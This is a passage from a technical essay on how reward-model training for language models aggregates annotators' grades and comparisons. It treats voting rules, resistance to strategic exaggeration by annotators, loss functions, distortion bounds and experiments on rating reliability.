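The argument against complete protection relies on cycles, so a rule might still be safe on a more limited set of pairs. Balinski and Laraki prove that the majority-gauge is the only rule that meets the same conditions and is strategy-proof on polarized pairs, as long as the scale has enough grades to express every preference.

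In the proof, annotators exaggerate their grades one at a time, as before. A polarized pair stays polarized when an annotator gives one response a 5 and the other a 1, so the rule must agree with the majority throughout. As the previous section showed, only the majority-gauge agrees with the majority on every polarized pair, ties aside. The original blue-sky pair is polarized, and even if annotators 4 and 5 give A a 1 and B a 5, A's median stays at 4 and B's at 3.

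This protects the pairs on which people are most tempted to exaggerate. But in small panels, where ties are common, majority judgment's tie-break is open to manipulation even on a polarized pair. Suppose five annotators give these grades:

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grade for B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Both medians are 4. A wins the tie-break because its next grade is a 3 and B's is a 2. If annotator 4 lowers A's grade from 3 to 1, A's next grade becomes 1, below B's 2, so B wins.

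Some practical evidence also supports medians. Balinski and Laraki describe an analysis of a figure skating competition with nine judges. Under a rule that added up points, any one judge could have produced their preferred order of finish by changing their own scores. Majority judgment left far fewer opportunities for this kind of manipulation. The majority-gauge also resisted manipulation better than adding up points, approval voting or the Borda rule in tests that resampled ballots from election experiments and polls.

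The political scientist Jack Nagel objected that offering several grades may tempt people to exaggerate even when they know nothing about how others will vote. Balinski and Laraki reply that this hasn't happened in practice. They also argue that resistance to manipulation is valuable only if a rule gives good results when people are honest. The median's protection against exaggeration is therefore of little value to a developer who thinks B should win the blue-sky example.

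### When only a few people grade each response

A median offers little protection if a dishonest annotator is the only person who grades a response. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, prove that neither the average nor the median limits how far one person can move a response's score in this situation. They propose a regularized median, which chooses the value z that minimizes

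$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_i |z-x_i|$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is annotator i's grade, and L is the most any one annotator can change the result. The first term pulls the result toward zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, a developer could measure grades from the midpoint, so that a 3 counts as 0 and a 5 as 2. With L at 0.5, one grade of 5 gives a response a score of 3.5, two give it 4, and it takes four to reach 5.

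This treats honest and dishonest grades alike, so an excellent response seen by one honest annotator also gets only 3.5. A developer would have to be careful when comparing responses with different numbers of grades. The limit applies to each account, so someone with many accounts can still have a large effect.

### Strategic annotators in reward learning

Asking for comparisons doesn't remove the problem once a reward model learns from many pairs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want the trained model to serve their own preferences. Suppose annotator 1 values only detail and annotator 2 values only warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If the developer estimates both annotators' preferences correctly and adds them up, A wins by 1 to 0.75.

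Annotator 1 can instead label many pairs as if warmth were a fault. The two annotators' apparent preferences about warmth then cancel out, so only detail counts and B wins. Annotator 1's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while annotator 2's falls from 0.5 to zero. No single comparison records how strongly annotator 1 feels, but the pattern of labels across pairs has the same effect as an exaggerated grade. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic annotator can make an existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

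Complete protection also limits how much benefit a method can guarantee. With k annotators, they prove that any fully strategy-proof method can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, or 20% with five annotators. The proof uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Broadly, a strategy-proof method must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options. Either approach can produce little total benefit, because one person's favorite may be worthless to everyone else and the two fixed options may be worthless to everybody.

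Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategy-proof. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, along with the uncertainty in those estimates. It then takes the median value for each feature across annotators, and chooses the model that does best under the least favorable values within that uncertainty. If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per annotator, the bounds are roughly

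$$\text{gain from misreporting} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of benefit} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The factors κ and c are larger when the comparisons cover the relevant responses poorly. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each annotator halves the bound on the gain from misreporting. The loss is measured against the best possible average benefit. Adding annotators reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

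These guarantees assume that every annotator's reward is linear in known features and that the model can vary each feature independently. The second assumption seems unrealistic for many features of text. For example, a response can't easily become much more detailed without also becoming longer.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reduce each annotator's preferences to a vote on every pair the model will face, so exaggeration has no effect. They also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is strategy-proof if preferences are linear in known features, annotators always choose the response they prefer, and training uses the same mix of pairs that the model will face later.

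Under those conditions, the trained model has the same effect on each person as picking an annotator at random for every pair and following that annotator's choice. If three of five annotators prefer A on a pair, this procedure chooses A 60% of the time, and A's supporters can't raise that share by misreporting. The proof applies to a model that chooses between responses at the rates the comparisons imply, not to one trained further to favor whichever response has the highest reward. Annotators have an incentive to manipulate Borda scores when a model is trained further in this way.

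Guarding against exaggeration again loses information about how strongly annotators feel. If a small group cares a lot and a large majority has a slight preference the other way, picking annotators at random can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a much smaller loss in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and language model responses. In the language model data, which had 2,387 annotators, some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

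Other researchers accept some manipulation but limit it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that limits how much a group can gain from manipulation, with the limit depending on the group's share of the population. Developers can also reward honesty. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), workers gain more influence or payment over time by reporting honestly than by misreporting. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) builds on a classic payment scheme that removes the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

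### Recognizing exaggeration in the data

Li and colleagues' result suggests looking for an unusual number of grades at the ends of the scale. But honest annotators can produce the same pattern, because some people use the ends of a scale more than others do and some responses divide people. Balinski and Laraki treat many high and many low grades as a sign of a polarizing candidate. In the 2012 French poll, almost 10% of voters gave Nicolas Sarkozy the top grade and 32% gave him the lowest, compared with under 3% and 9% for the centrist François Bayrou.

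Annotators may also have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common, and someone who wants to finish quickly might click on whichever end of the scale is closest. The total number of extreme grades therefore says little by itself. It's more useful to see where they occur:

| Where extreme grades cluster | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
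| One annotator, on every topic | A habit of using the ends of the scale | Whether the same person repeats the grades later |
| One response, from many annotators | A response that divides people | The reasons annotators give |
| One annotator, on one topic or company | Exaggeration, or a strong honest opinion | Whether the pattern disappears when the source is hidden |
| Many new accounts, on the same responses | An organized campaign | When the accounts joined and what else they graded |

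Researchers can test whether an annotator exaggerates by including responses whose grades follow clearly from the written guidelines. Asking the annotator to compare two responses won't reveal exaggeration, because exaggeration doesn't change how the annotator ranks them. Suppose an annotator correctly gives 3s to ordinary responses about cooking, but only 1s and 5s to equally ordinary responses about a company they work for. This would be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration. A single pair of grades, such as a 5 and a 1, is weaker evidence, because the annotator may honestly think one response is excellent and the other dangerous.

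## Training a reward model that follows the chosen rule

Developers who collect grades rarely combine them with an explicit voting rule before training. They train the reward model on the individual grades and choose a loss function, the formula that measures how far the model's scores are from those grades. When several annotators grade the same response differently, the loss function determines how the model combines their grades into one score, so it works as a voting rule.

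### Loss functions as voting rules

Suppose the reward model can give each response any score, r, and annotators give one response the grades x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>. With squared error, training minimizes

$$(r-x_1)^2+(r-x_2)^2+\dots+(r-x_n)^2$$

This sum is smallest when r is the average grade. In the blue-sky example, response A has grades of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1, so its best score is 3.0. That score gives a total squared error of 8, compared with 13 for a score of 4. Response B has grades of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, so its best score is 3.4, and B wins. Squared error therefore reproduces score voting.

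With absolute error, training minimizes the sum of the distances |r − x<sub>i</sub>|. Raising r slightly moves it away from every grade below it and toward every grade above it, so the sum stops falling when equally many grades lie on each side. The best score is therefore the median, which is 4 for A and 3 for B, so A wins. But absolute error doesn't break ties between equal medians, so a developer who wants majority judgment has to add its tie-break. With an even number of grades, any score between the two middle ones also minimizes the sum.

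Statisticians often use a compromise called the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 1, A scores 3.33 and B scores 3.40. With a threshold of 0.5, A scores 3.67 and B scores 3.33. An engineer who adjusts the threshold to limit the effect of outliers may not realize that this can change the winner.

The developer could also reduce each ballot to a comparison. Three annotators then prefer A and two prefer B, so the best Bradley-Terry fit puts A's reward above B's by log(3/2), or 0.41.

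| Training data | Loss | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Squared error | A 3.0, B 3.4 | B |
| Grades | Absolute error | A 4, B 3 | A |
| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | A ahead by 0.41 | A |

If the same people grade both responses, the developer can instead train on each person's grade for A minus their grade for B. The five differences are +1, +1, +1, −3 and −2. Squared error fits their average, −0.4, which gives B the same lead as before, but a lenient annotator's extra points now cancel even if other people grade other pairs. Absolute error fits the median difference, +1. The median is positive whenever more than half of the annotators prefer A, so absolute error follows the majority on a single pair. With three responses, however, the median differences can form a cycle that no set of scores can match.

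### Predicting every grade

A developer who hasn't settled on a rule can train the reward model to predict the whole grade distribution. For each response, the model outputs a probability for every grade from 1 to 5, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each annotator's actual grade. The best fit for a single response matches the shares in the data:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
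|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The developer can use these probabilities to compute the average, the median, a total with unevenly spaced points, or the share of annotators who would give at least a 3 (60% for A and 100% for B). The developer can also change the rule later without retraining the reward model.

Majority rule is the exception, because it depends on how each annotator graded both responses, and the two distributions don't show that. If we draw one grade at random for each response, B's grade is higher 40% of the time, A's is higher 36% of the time, and they are equal the rest of the time, even though 60% of the annotators prefer A. A developer who might want to follow the majority has to keep the comparisons as well.

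*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model with this kind of output on comparisons instead of grades. Training maximizes the probability that a grade drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn independently for the rejected response. The paper shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this method. It also argues that a distribution with two peaks can reveal disagreement among annotators.

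But comparisons alone can't determine where the peaks are. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The model fits this exactly if B always gets a 3, while A gets a 5 with probability 60% and a 1 otherwise. It fits just as well if A always gets a 3, while B gets a 1 with probability 60% and a 5 otherwise. A looks polarizing in the first version and B in the second. The paper's remedy is to label some responses as good, normal or bad and train the model to put most of the probability in the matching part of the scale.

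### Comparisons that record a strength

Many projects ask annotators how much better one response is. Suppose the three annotators who prefer A call it "slightly better", and the two who prefer B call it "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to include these answers in the Bradley-Terry loss. Using values that developers have used before, we get different winners:

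| Method | "Slightly better" | "Significantly better" | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the strength | – | – | 0.41 |
| Require a larger gap (margin) | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Give the comparison more weight | 1 | 3 | −0.69 |
| Treat it as a probability | 0.75 | 0.95 | −0.12 |

With weights, some votes count more than others in the loss. A has three votes of weight 1 and B has two of weight 3, so the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is log(3/6), or −0.69, which favors B. With probabilities, the best fit depends on the average label. The three annotators who prefer A each contribute 0.75 and the other two each contribute 0.05, so the average is 0.47 and B is slightly ahead.

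The margin method, which Meta tried for Llama 2, hardly changes the result. It subtracts a margin, m, from the reward gap in the loss, so a strong preference still incurs a noticeable penalty until the gap is large. But when two responses have equal rewards, a comparison's pull on the gap is 1/(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). This is between 0.5 and 1 for any non-negative margin, so a strong preference never has more than twice the pull of the weakest one. "Slightly better" has a pull of 0.73 and "significantly better" 0.95, so three slight preferences outweigh two strong ones. A developer who wants an intense minority to be able to win against a much larger group should use weights instead.

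Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the probability method a theoretical basis. They assume that an annotator's label equals, on average, the share of the population that prefers the first response, an assumption they call the wisdom of the crowd. To make the assumption more realistic, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

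Under this guideline, annotators estimate how many people would agree that a response is better, rather than how much better it is. Almost everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake, so the label should be close to 1 even if the mistake hardly matters. If annotators follow the guideline well, the average label approaches the share of people who prefer A, and training follows the majority. If they use the labels to express how strongly they feel, the result is closer to score voting. In our example, with "significantly better" counting as 1, A wins only if "slightly better" counts as more than 0.83.

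Finer labels help because they contain less noise. If 75% of people prefer A, a label of 0.75 is exactly right, while a plain comparison records a 1 three times out of four and a 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. In their experiments, five-level labels raised a small Llama model's accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark from 76.7% to 81.0%. However, the labels came from another reward model and were generated to satisfy the assumption, so the experiments don't show whether people can estimate how many others would agree with them.

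Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these margins, weights and probabilities by hand. They instead learn thresholds that divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each label. With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, for example, a gap of 1 falls in the interval for "slightly better". The probability of that label at a gap of s is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-s)}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.5-s)}}$$

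Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together, and the resulting models predict held-out labels to within one level about 85% of the time.

Learned thresholds can still decide the winner. B wins our example with the thresholds above, but A wins if the inner ones move from ±0.5 to ±1. The thresholds reflect how annotators use the labels across the whole dataset, which may have little to do with how much the developer wants strong preferences to count. They should be symmetric around zero, because otherwise swapping the two responses could change the size of the gap or even the winner, which would violate neutrality.

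### Grades as comparisons with a threshold

SCoRa, the model by Fageot and colleagues that combines grades with comparisons, learns its baseline for grades, or threshold, from the data. Suppose we measure grades from the middle of the scale, so that 1 to 5 becomes −2 to 2. If s is the response's reward minus the threshold, the penalty for a grade of t is

$$\Phi(s)-t\,s$$

Φ is a convex function whose slope at s is the average grade the model predicts for such a response. Its form depends on what the developer assumes about noise in the grades. If the noise follows a bell curve, Φ(s) is s²/2 and the penalty amounts to squared error. Comparisons have a similar penalty, with the other response's reward in place of the threshold. SCoRa also adds a small penalty on large values, which guarantees that exactly one set of rewards fits best.

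We can work out which voting rule this is when each response's reward can be set independently. If the data contain only grades, then at the best fit

$$\frac{r}{v}+n\,\Phi'(r-\theta)=\text{total of the response's grades}$$

where θ is the threshold, n is the number of grades, and v determines how weak the penalty on large rewards is. The left side increases with r. If two responses have the same number of grades, the one with the higher total therefore has the higher reward, whatever the form of Φ. SCoRa is then score voting.

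Adding comparisons to the grades moves the result toward majority rule. Measured from the middle of the scale, A's five grades sum to 0 and B's sum to 2. Now add the same annotators' five comparisons, each recorded as +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other. A wins three and loses two, so its total rises to 1 while B's falls to 1, and the two responses tie. If each comparison counted for 2, A would win, and if each counted for 0.5, B would win. A developer who collects both formats still has to decide how much each should count.

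Fageot and colleagues prove that raising a response's grade never lowers its reward relative to the threshold, even when responses share features. But it can raise another response's reward more. Suppose response A has 1 unit of some feature, response B has 2, and the feature's weight is 0, so the two tie. If a higher grade for A raises the weight to 0.5, A's reward becomes 0.5 and B's becomes 1. The higher grade has broken the tie in B's favor, but positive responsiveness requires it to break the tie in A's favor.

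Adding a grade moves a response up relative to the threshold only if the new grade is higher than the one the model predicts. An extra 4 therefore lowers a response with a predicted grade of 4.5, just as it would lower an average of 4.5. Adding a comparison that records only a win always increases the preferred response's lead over the other one. But if the comparison also records how much better the response is, "slightly better" can reduce the lead when the model predicts a larger difference.

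The last guarantee is that, without shared features, adding, removing or changing one judgment moves the list of rewards by a distance of at most 4vM, where M is the largest possible value of a grade or comparison and v is the larger of the settings for the rewards and the threshold. With v at 1 and M at 2, this limit is 8, which is too loose to be much use. Reducing v to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.8, but also pulls every reward toward zero. The limit applies to each judgment rather than each person, so someone who submits 100 grades can have up to 100 times as much effect as someone who submits one.

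### A reversal that grades don't prevent

When a reward model computes every reward from shared features, training on grades can reverse a unanimous preference, just as training on comparisons can. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight, and annotators grade three responses on a slider from −10 to 10:

| Response | Feature | Average grade | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
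| A | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.94 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 9.71 |

The weight that minimizes the squared error is

$$\frac{1\times 1+2\times 0.5+10\times 10}{1^2+2^2+10^2}=\frac{102}{105}\approx 0.97$$

B therefore gets a higher reward than A despite its lower average grade, and it would even if every annotator graded A higher. C contributes 100 of the 105 in the denominator, so it almost completely determines the weight. Collecting more grades wouldn't help, because the fit already uses the correct averages.

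If the medians equal these averages, fitting the weight to them with absolute error gives exactly 1, which still reverses A and B. If everyone prefers C to A and A to B, Bradley-Terry training on their comparisons also gives the feature a positive weight and reverses A and B. No reward of this form can rank C first, A second and B third, because it must either rise or fall steadily with the feature. The developer needs a more flexible reward model, and should check whether its scores on held-out responses reproduce the order of the average or median grades.

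### Why the size of a reward matters

The theorems about voting concern which response wins, but the size of its lead also affects the last stage of training, through the factor e<sup>βr</sup>. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the blue-sky example gives:

| Reward from | A's lead | Share of A with β = 1 | Share of A with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grades | −0.4 | 40% | 12% |
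| Median grades | 1 | 73% | 99% |
| Comparisons | 0.41 | 60% | 88% |

The median and the comparisons both favor A, but the median pushes the language model toward A much harder.

This undermines one of the main arguments for medians, that the winner doesn't depend on how the grades are spaced. If the values 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 replace the grades 1 to 5, A still wins, but its lead grows from 1 to 4. With β at 1, the trained model then writes A 98% of the time instead of 73%. A developer who uses medians because the steps between grades may be unequal still has to assign numbers to the grades before using the medians as rewards.

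Changing β multiplies every gap by the same factor, so it can't correct their relative sizes. This matters most when training covers many prompts, because the language model changes most where the gaps are largest.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Suppose a developer can choose between two versions of a language model. The first gives the correct dose of a medicine where the second gives a dangerous one, but the second explains why the sky is blue a little more clearly. Annotators can say which response is better on each prompt, but the developer can't tell from their comparisons which improvement matters more.

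Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that receives only comparisons of responses to the same prompt can always find the model that the developer likes best. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. A hospital and a children's publisher might agree about which response is better on each prompt, but the hospital might care more about the prompt that asks for a dose and the publisher about the one that asks for an explanation. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method given these comparisons and the same two models must choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the model it likes less.

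The theorem concerns only the developer's preferences, so it doesn't depend on annotators disagreeing. It also assumes that each comparison shows definitively which response is better. It matters only when the developer has to make a trade-off. If one model could give the best response to both prompts, comparisons would be enough to identify it. In practice, limited capacity and the penalty for moving away from the starting model force trade-offs, and Whitfill and Slocum saw responses to some prompts get worse during training as responses to others improved.

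The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that fixing an obvious spelling mistake would then look as large an improvement as replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice, because almost everyone would choose the better response in both cases. Most datasets also have only one comparison per pair of responses, which can't show how often people would choose each one.

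Their solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Training then minimizes the squared error between this amount and the difference between the two responses' rewards. They prove that, with enough data to cover every prompt and response, the model with the highest average reward is the one the developer likes best. The proof assumes that the amounts match the developer's own values, that a dollar is always worth the same, and that preferences over models follow expected utility theory, so that gains on separate prompts add up.

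Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary grades for this purpose because a response graded 1 out of 5 isn't five times worse than one graded 5, but their theorem doesn't need such ratios. In an appendix, they show that adding a different constant to the rewards on each prompt doesn't affect which model is best. Grades would therefore be enough if a difference of one point were worth the same on every prompt. If correcting the dose raises one grade from 1 to 4, and clearer wording raises two others from 4 to 5, the correction ranks first by points gained, 3 to 2, while the clearer wording ranks first by number of wins.

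A short scale limits how large a difference grades can record. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and each of two style improvements is worth 0.2. On a scale from 1 to 5, the correction can gain at most 4 points, so five style improvements of one point each would outweigh it. A developer could give the lowest grade a much lower value, or keep medical prompts separate and decide directly how much they should count.

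Amounts of money are also hard to compare across annotators, because richer people can offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. But this assumes that everyone cares equally on average, and it would shrink the amounts from a doctor who sees mostly dangerous responses.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

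With many users, comparisons may not identify the best response even on a single prompt. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and that the goal is the highest average utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

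They also assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model. A user with utilities u and v for two responses chooses the one worth u with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(u-v)}}$$

where η measures how reliably people choose what they prefer and is the same for everyone. With only one comparison per user, even an unlimited number of users can't guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

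when there are many possible responses. Borda scores, which Bradley-Terry training follows under ideal conditions, have a distortion of at most the square of this number if training can move as far from the starting model as it likes.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
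| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss is greater when people choose more reliably. People often pick the wrong response by mistake when their preference is slight but rarely when it is strong, so the frequency of mistakes indicates how strong a preference is. If nobody makes mistakes, slight and strong preferences lead to the same choices.

The worst case is Dahl's problem of the intense minority. Suppose η is 5 and response A has utility 1 for 19.9% of users and 0 for the rest. Every other response has utility 0 for that minority and 0.1 for everyone else. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses against A only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. No method can distinguish A from the others, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

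One method does as well as this limit allows. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't give responses scores. It looks for a language model whose responses users would choose at least half the time, on average, over those of any other permitted model. The proof uses the shape of the probability curve, which is steepest when two utilities are equal. If ℓ is the curve's average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1, divided by η, then

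$$\text{chance of choosing the response worth } u-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\left(\tfrac14 u-\ell v\right)$$

The right side is linear, so the inequality also holds for averages over users and responses. Let u be the average utility of the Nash model and v that of the best permitted model. Users choose the Nash model's responses at least half the time, so the left side can't be negative. Therefore v is at most u/(4ℓ), and the factor 1/(4ℓ) equals the lower limit above.

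This guarantee still holds when the trained model must stay close to the starting one, but the limit for Borda scores doesn't. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which ordinary reward training does far worse. Suppose η is 10, and almost everyone values response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Two users in 10,000 value only B. Almost all comparisons are against C, which nearly always wins. Because of those two users, B beats C very slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward. If the starting model almost never writes C and can't move far, training mostly shifts it between A and B. It shifts toward B, whose average utility is 1/500 of A's.

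The example depends on the compared responses being very different from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad the loss can be when the two match. Still, a developer can reduce this risk by comparing responses drawn from the model about to be trained.

More information from each person can also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the full range of preferences, if those preferences have a simple enough structure. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead use information about users to train a model that can respond differently to different groups. They extend the Nash guarantee to every group at once, even if the groups overlap, and show that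 the distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members nearly all share a favorite response. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both are much closer to 1 than many of the theoretical limits.

Grades could avoid these losses by measuring utility directly. Suppose annotators round their true utilities to the nearest of five equally spaced grades. Each response's average grade is then within 0.125 of its true average utility, so the response with the highest average grade is at most 0.25 worse than the best one. In the example with the intense minority, A's average grade would be 0.2 and every other response's would be 0, so A would win.

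But this assumes that a utility of 1 is worth the same for everyone, and that everyone reports it with the same grade. The definition of distortion already includes the first assumption, because it averages utilities across users. So a developer who rejects score voting because one person's satisfaction can't be compared with another's can't use these limits as an argument against comparisons. If the developer doubts only that annotators use the grades in the same way, the limits still show what comparisons may lose, but averaging the grades may not recover it.

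## How reliably people grade and compare

Grades can show how strongly people feel, which comparisons often can't, but only if annotators grade reliably. Researchers have tested reliability by checking judgments against known answers, asking people to judge the same thing twice, and training reward models on grades and comparisons.

### Speed and accuracy when there is a right answer

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people's grades can be less informative than their direct comparisons, even though a developer can always turn two grades into a comparison by seeing which is higher. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. Each person was randomly assigned either to give numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs, or to see the same items in pairs and say which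 number was larger. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors, with a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers | Time to compare | Time to give numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
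| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no answer key, so their figures show how often people disagreed with each other.

Comparing items led to fewer errors and took less time than giving numbers in all seven tasks. But the difference in errors was small for taglines and search results, the tasks most like grading responses. It was largest for distances, where people who gave numbers did little better than chance. The times are medians for a whole task, and the comparison version probably required fewer answers because it grouped the items into pairs.

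Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by grading each one and checking which grade is higher. Converting grades into comparisons therefore doesn't recover the comparisons people would have made.

A noisy grade can still be worth more than an accurate comparison, because it can take many values and a comparison only two. Shah and colleagues analyze this trade-off with a model in which each item has a true quality and each judgment contains random error. If people give n grades, spread evenly over d items, and their errors have standard deviation σ, the average squared error in the estimated qualities is

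$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

When comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, their error follows the same formula, with their own σ, multiplied by a factor that depends on how noisy they are and how much the items differ. Collecting more data therefore doesn't favor either format. The choice depends mainly on how noisy each one is. The theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if the errors in grades are at least about nine times as large as those in comparisons, although a much smaller difference may be enough. Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot in which people judge a few items with known answers in both formats. For a reward model, these could be responses with planted factual errors.

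### Agreement between annotators

Many prompts have no answer key, so researchers often measure agreement instead. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected judgments of 800 machine translations from German to English. Sixteen university students graded the translations from 1 to 5, and 14 compared them in 400 pairs. Both groups judged some of the items twice. The table uses a measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

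| | Grades | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between annotators, after putting everyone's grades on the same scale | 0.28 | – |
| Between an annotator's first and second judgments | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between annotators, after removing the least consistent people | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between annotators, after removing the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Without any filtering, annotators agreed with each other almost equally well in the two formats. Students were more consistent with themselves when they compared, but the groups were so small that this could be due to chance. They also found comparing slightly easier, rating it 5.7 on average, against 4.8 for grading, on a scale where 10 was very easy. Students who graded had trouble weighing different kinds of mistakes, especially in long sentences with a few serious ones, while those who compared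 had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that grades are more reliable. But Kreutzer and colleagues got those figures by keeping eight of the 16 graders and five of the 14 people who compared, with a different cutoff for each group. When disputed translations are removed instead, comparisons are slightly more reliable. So the ranking of the two formats depends on how researchers filter the data.

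Filtering has an even larger effect in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) added comparisons to the grades in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. On a similar scale, agreement on the original comparisons was 0.49. It rose to 0.84 after the team removed outlying judgments and disputed pairs, as HelpSteer3's developers later did. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to a tie raised it further to 0.88. Agreement on grades for helpfulness was 0.79, but with this much filtering, we can learn little about the two formats from the difference.

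### When grades and comparisons conflict

If grades and comparisons measured the same thing, they would usually favor the same response. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Thirteen people graded the responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them. For each pair, the researchers averaged and rounded three people's grades and took a majority vote of three people's comparisons:

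| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favored the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats produced a tie | 13.3% |
| Grades tied, but comparisons picked a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparisons tied, but grades picked a winner | 17.5% |
| The two formats picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues call the last three rows inconsistent, which gives an inconsistency rate of about 59%. Most of these cases are ties in one format but not the other. Opposite winners are less common, but they make up about a third of the pairs that have a winner in both formats.

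Different people used each format, so this doesn't show that people contradict themselves. Within the comparison format, a fourth person agreed with the majority of three only 63% of the time, counting half when only one side called a tie. Some of the conflict may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people. In another test, people graded both responses side by side, and the order of those grades still differed from the order of the separate grades in 58% of pairs. The high rate therefore isn't specific to comparisons, and may come from seeing both responses at once or from noise.

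In some cases, the format seems to have changed what people paid attention to. For one pair, people who compared the responses preferred the dense one because the other seemed dull. People who graded the dense response penalized it for being dense and for not following the instructions.
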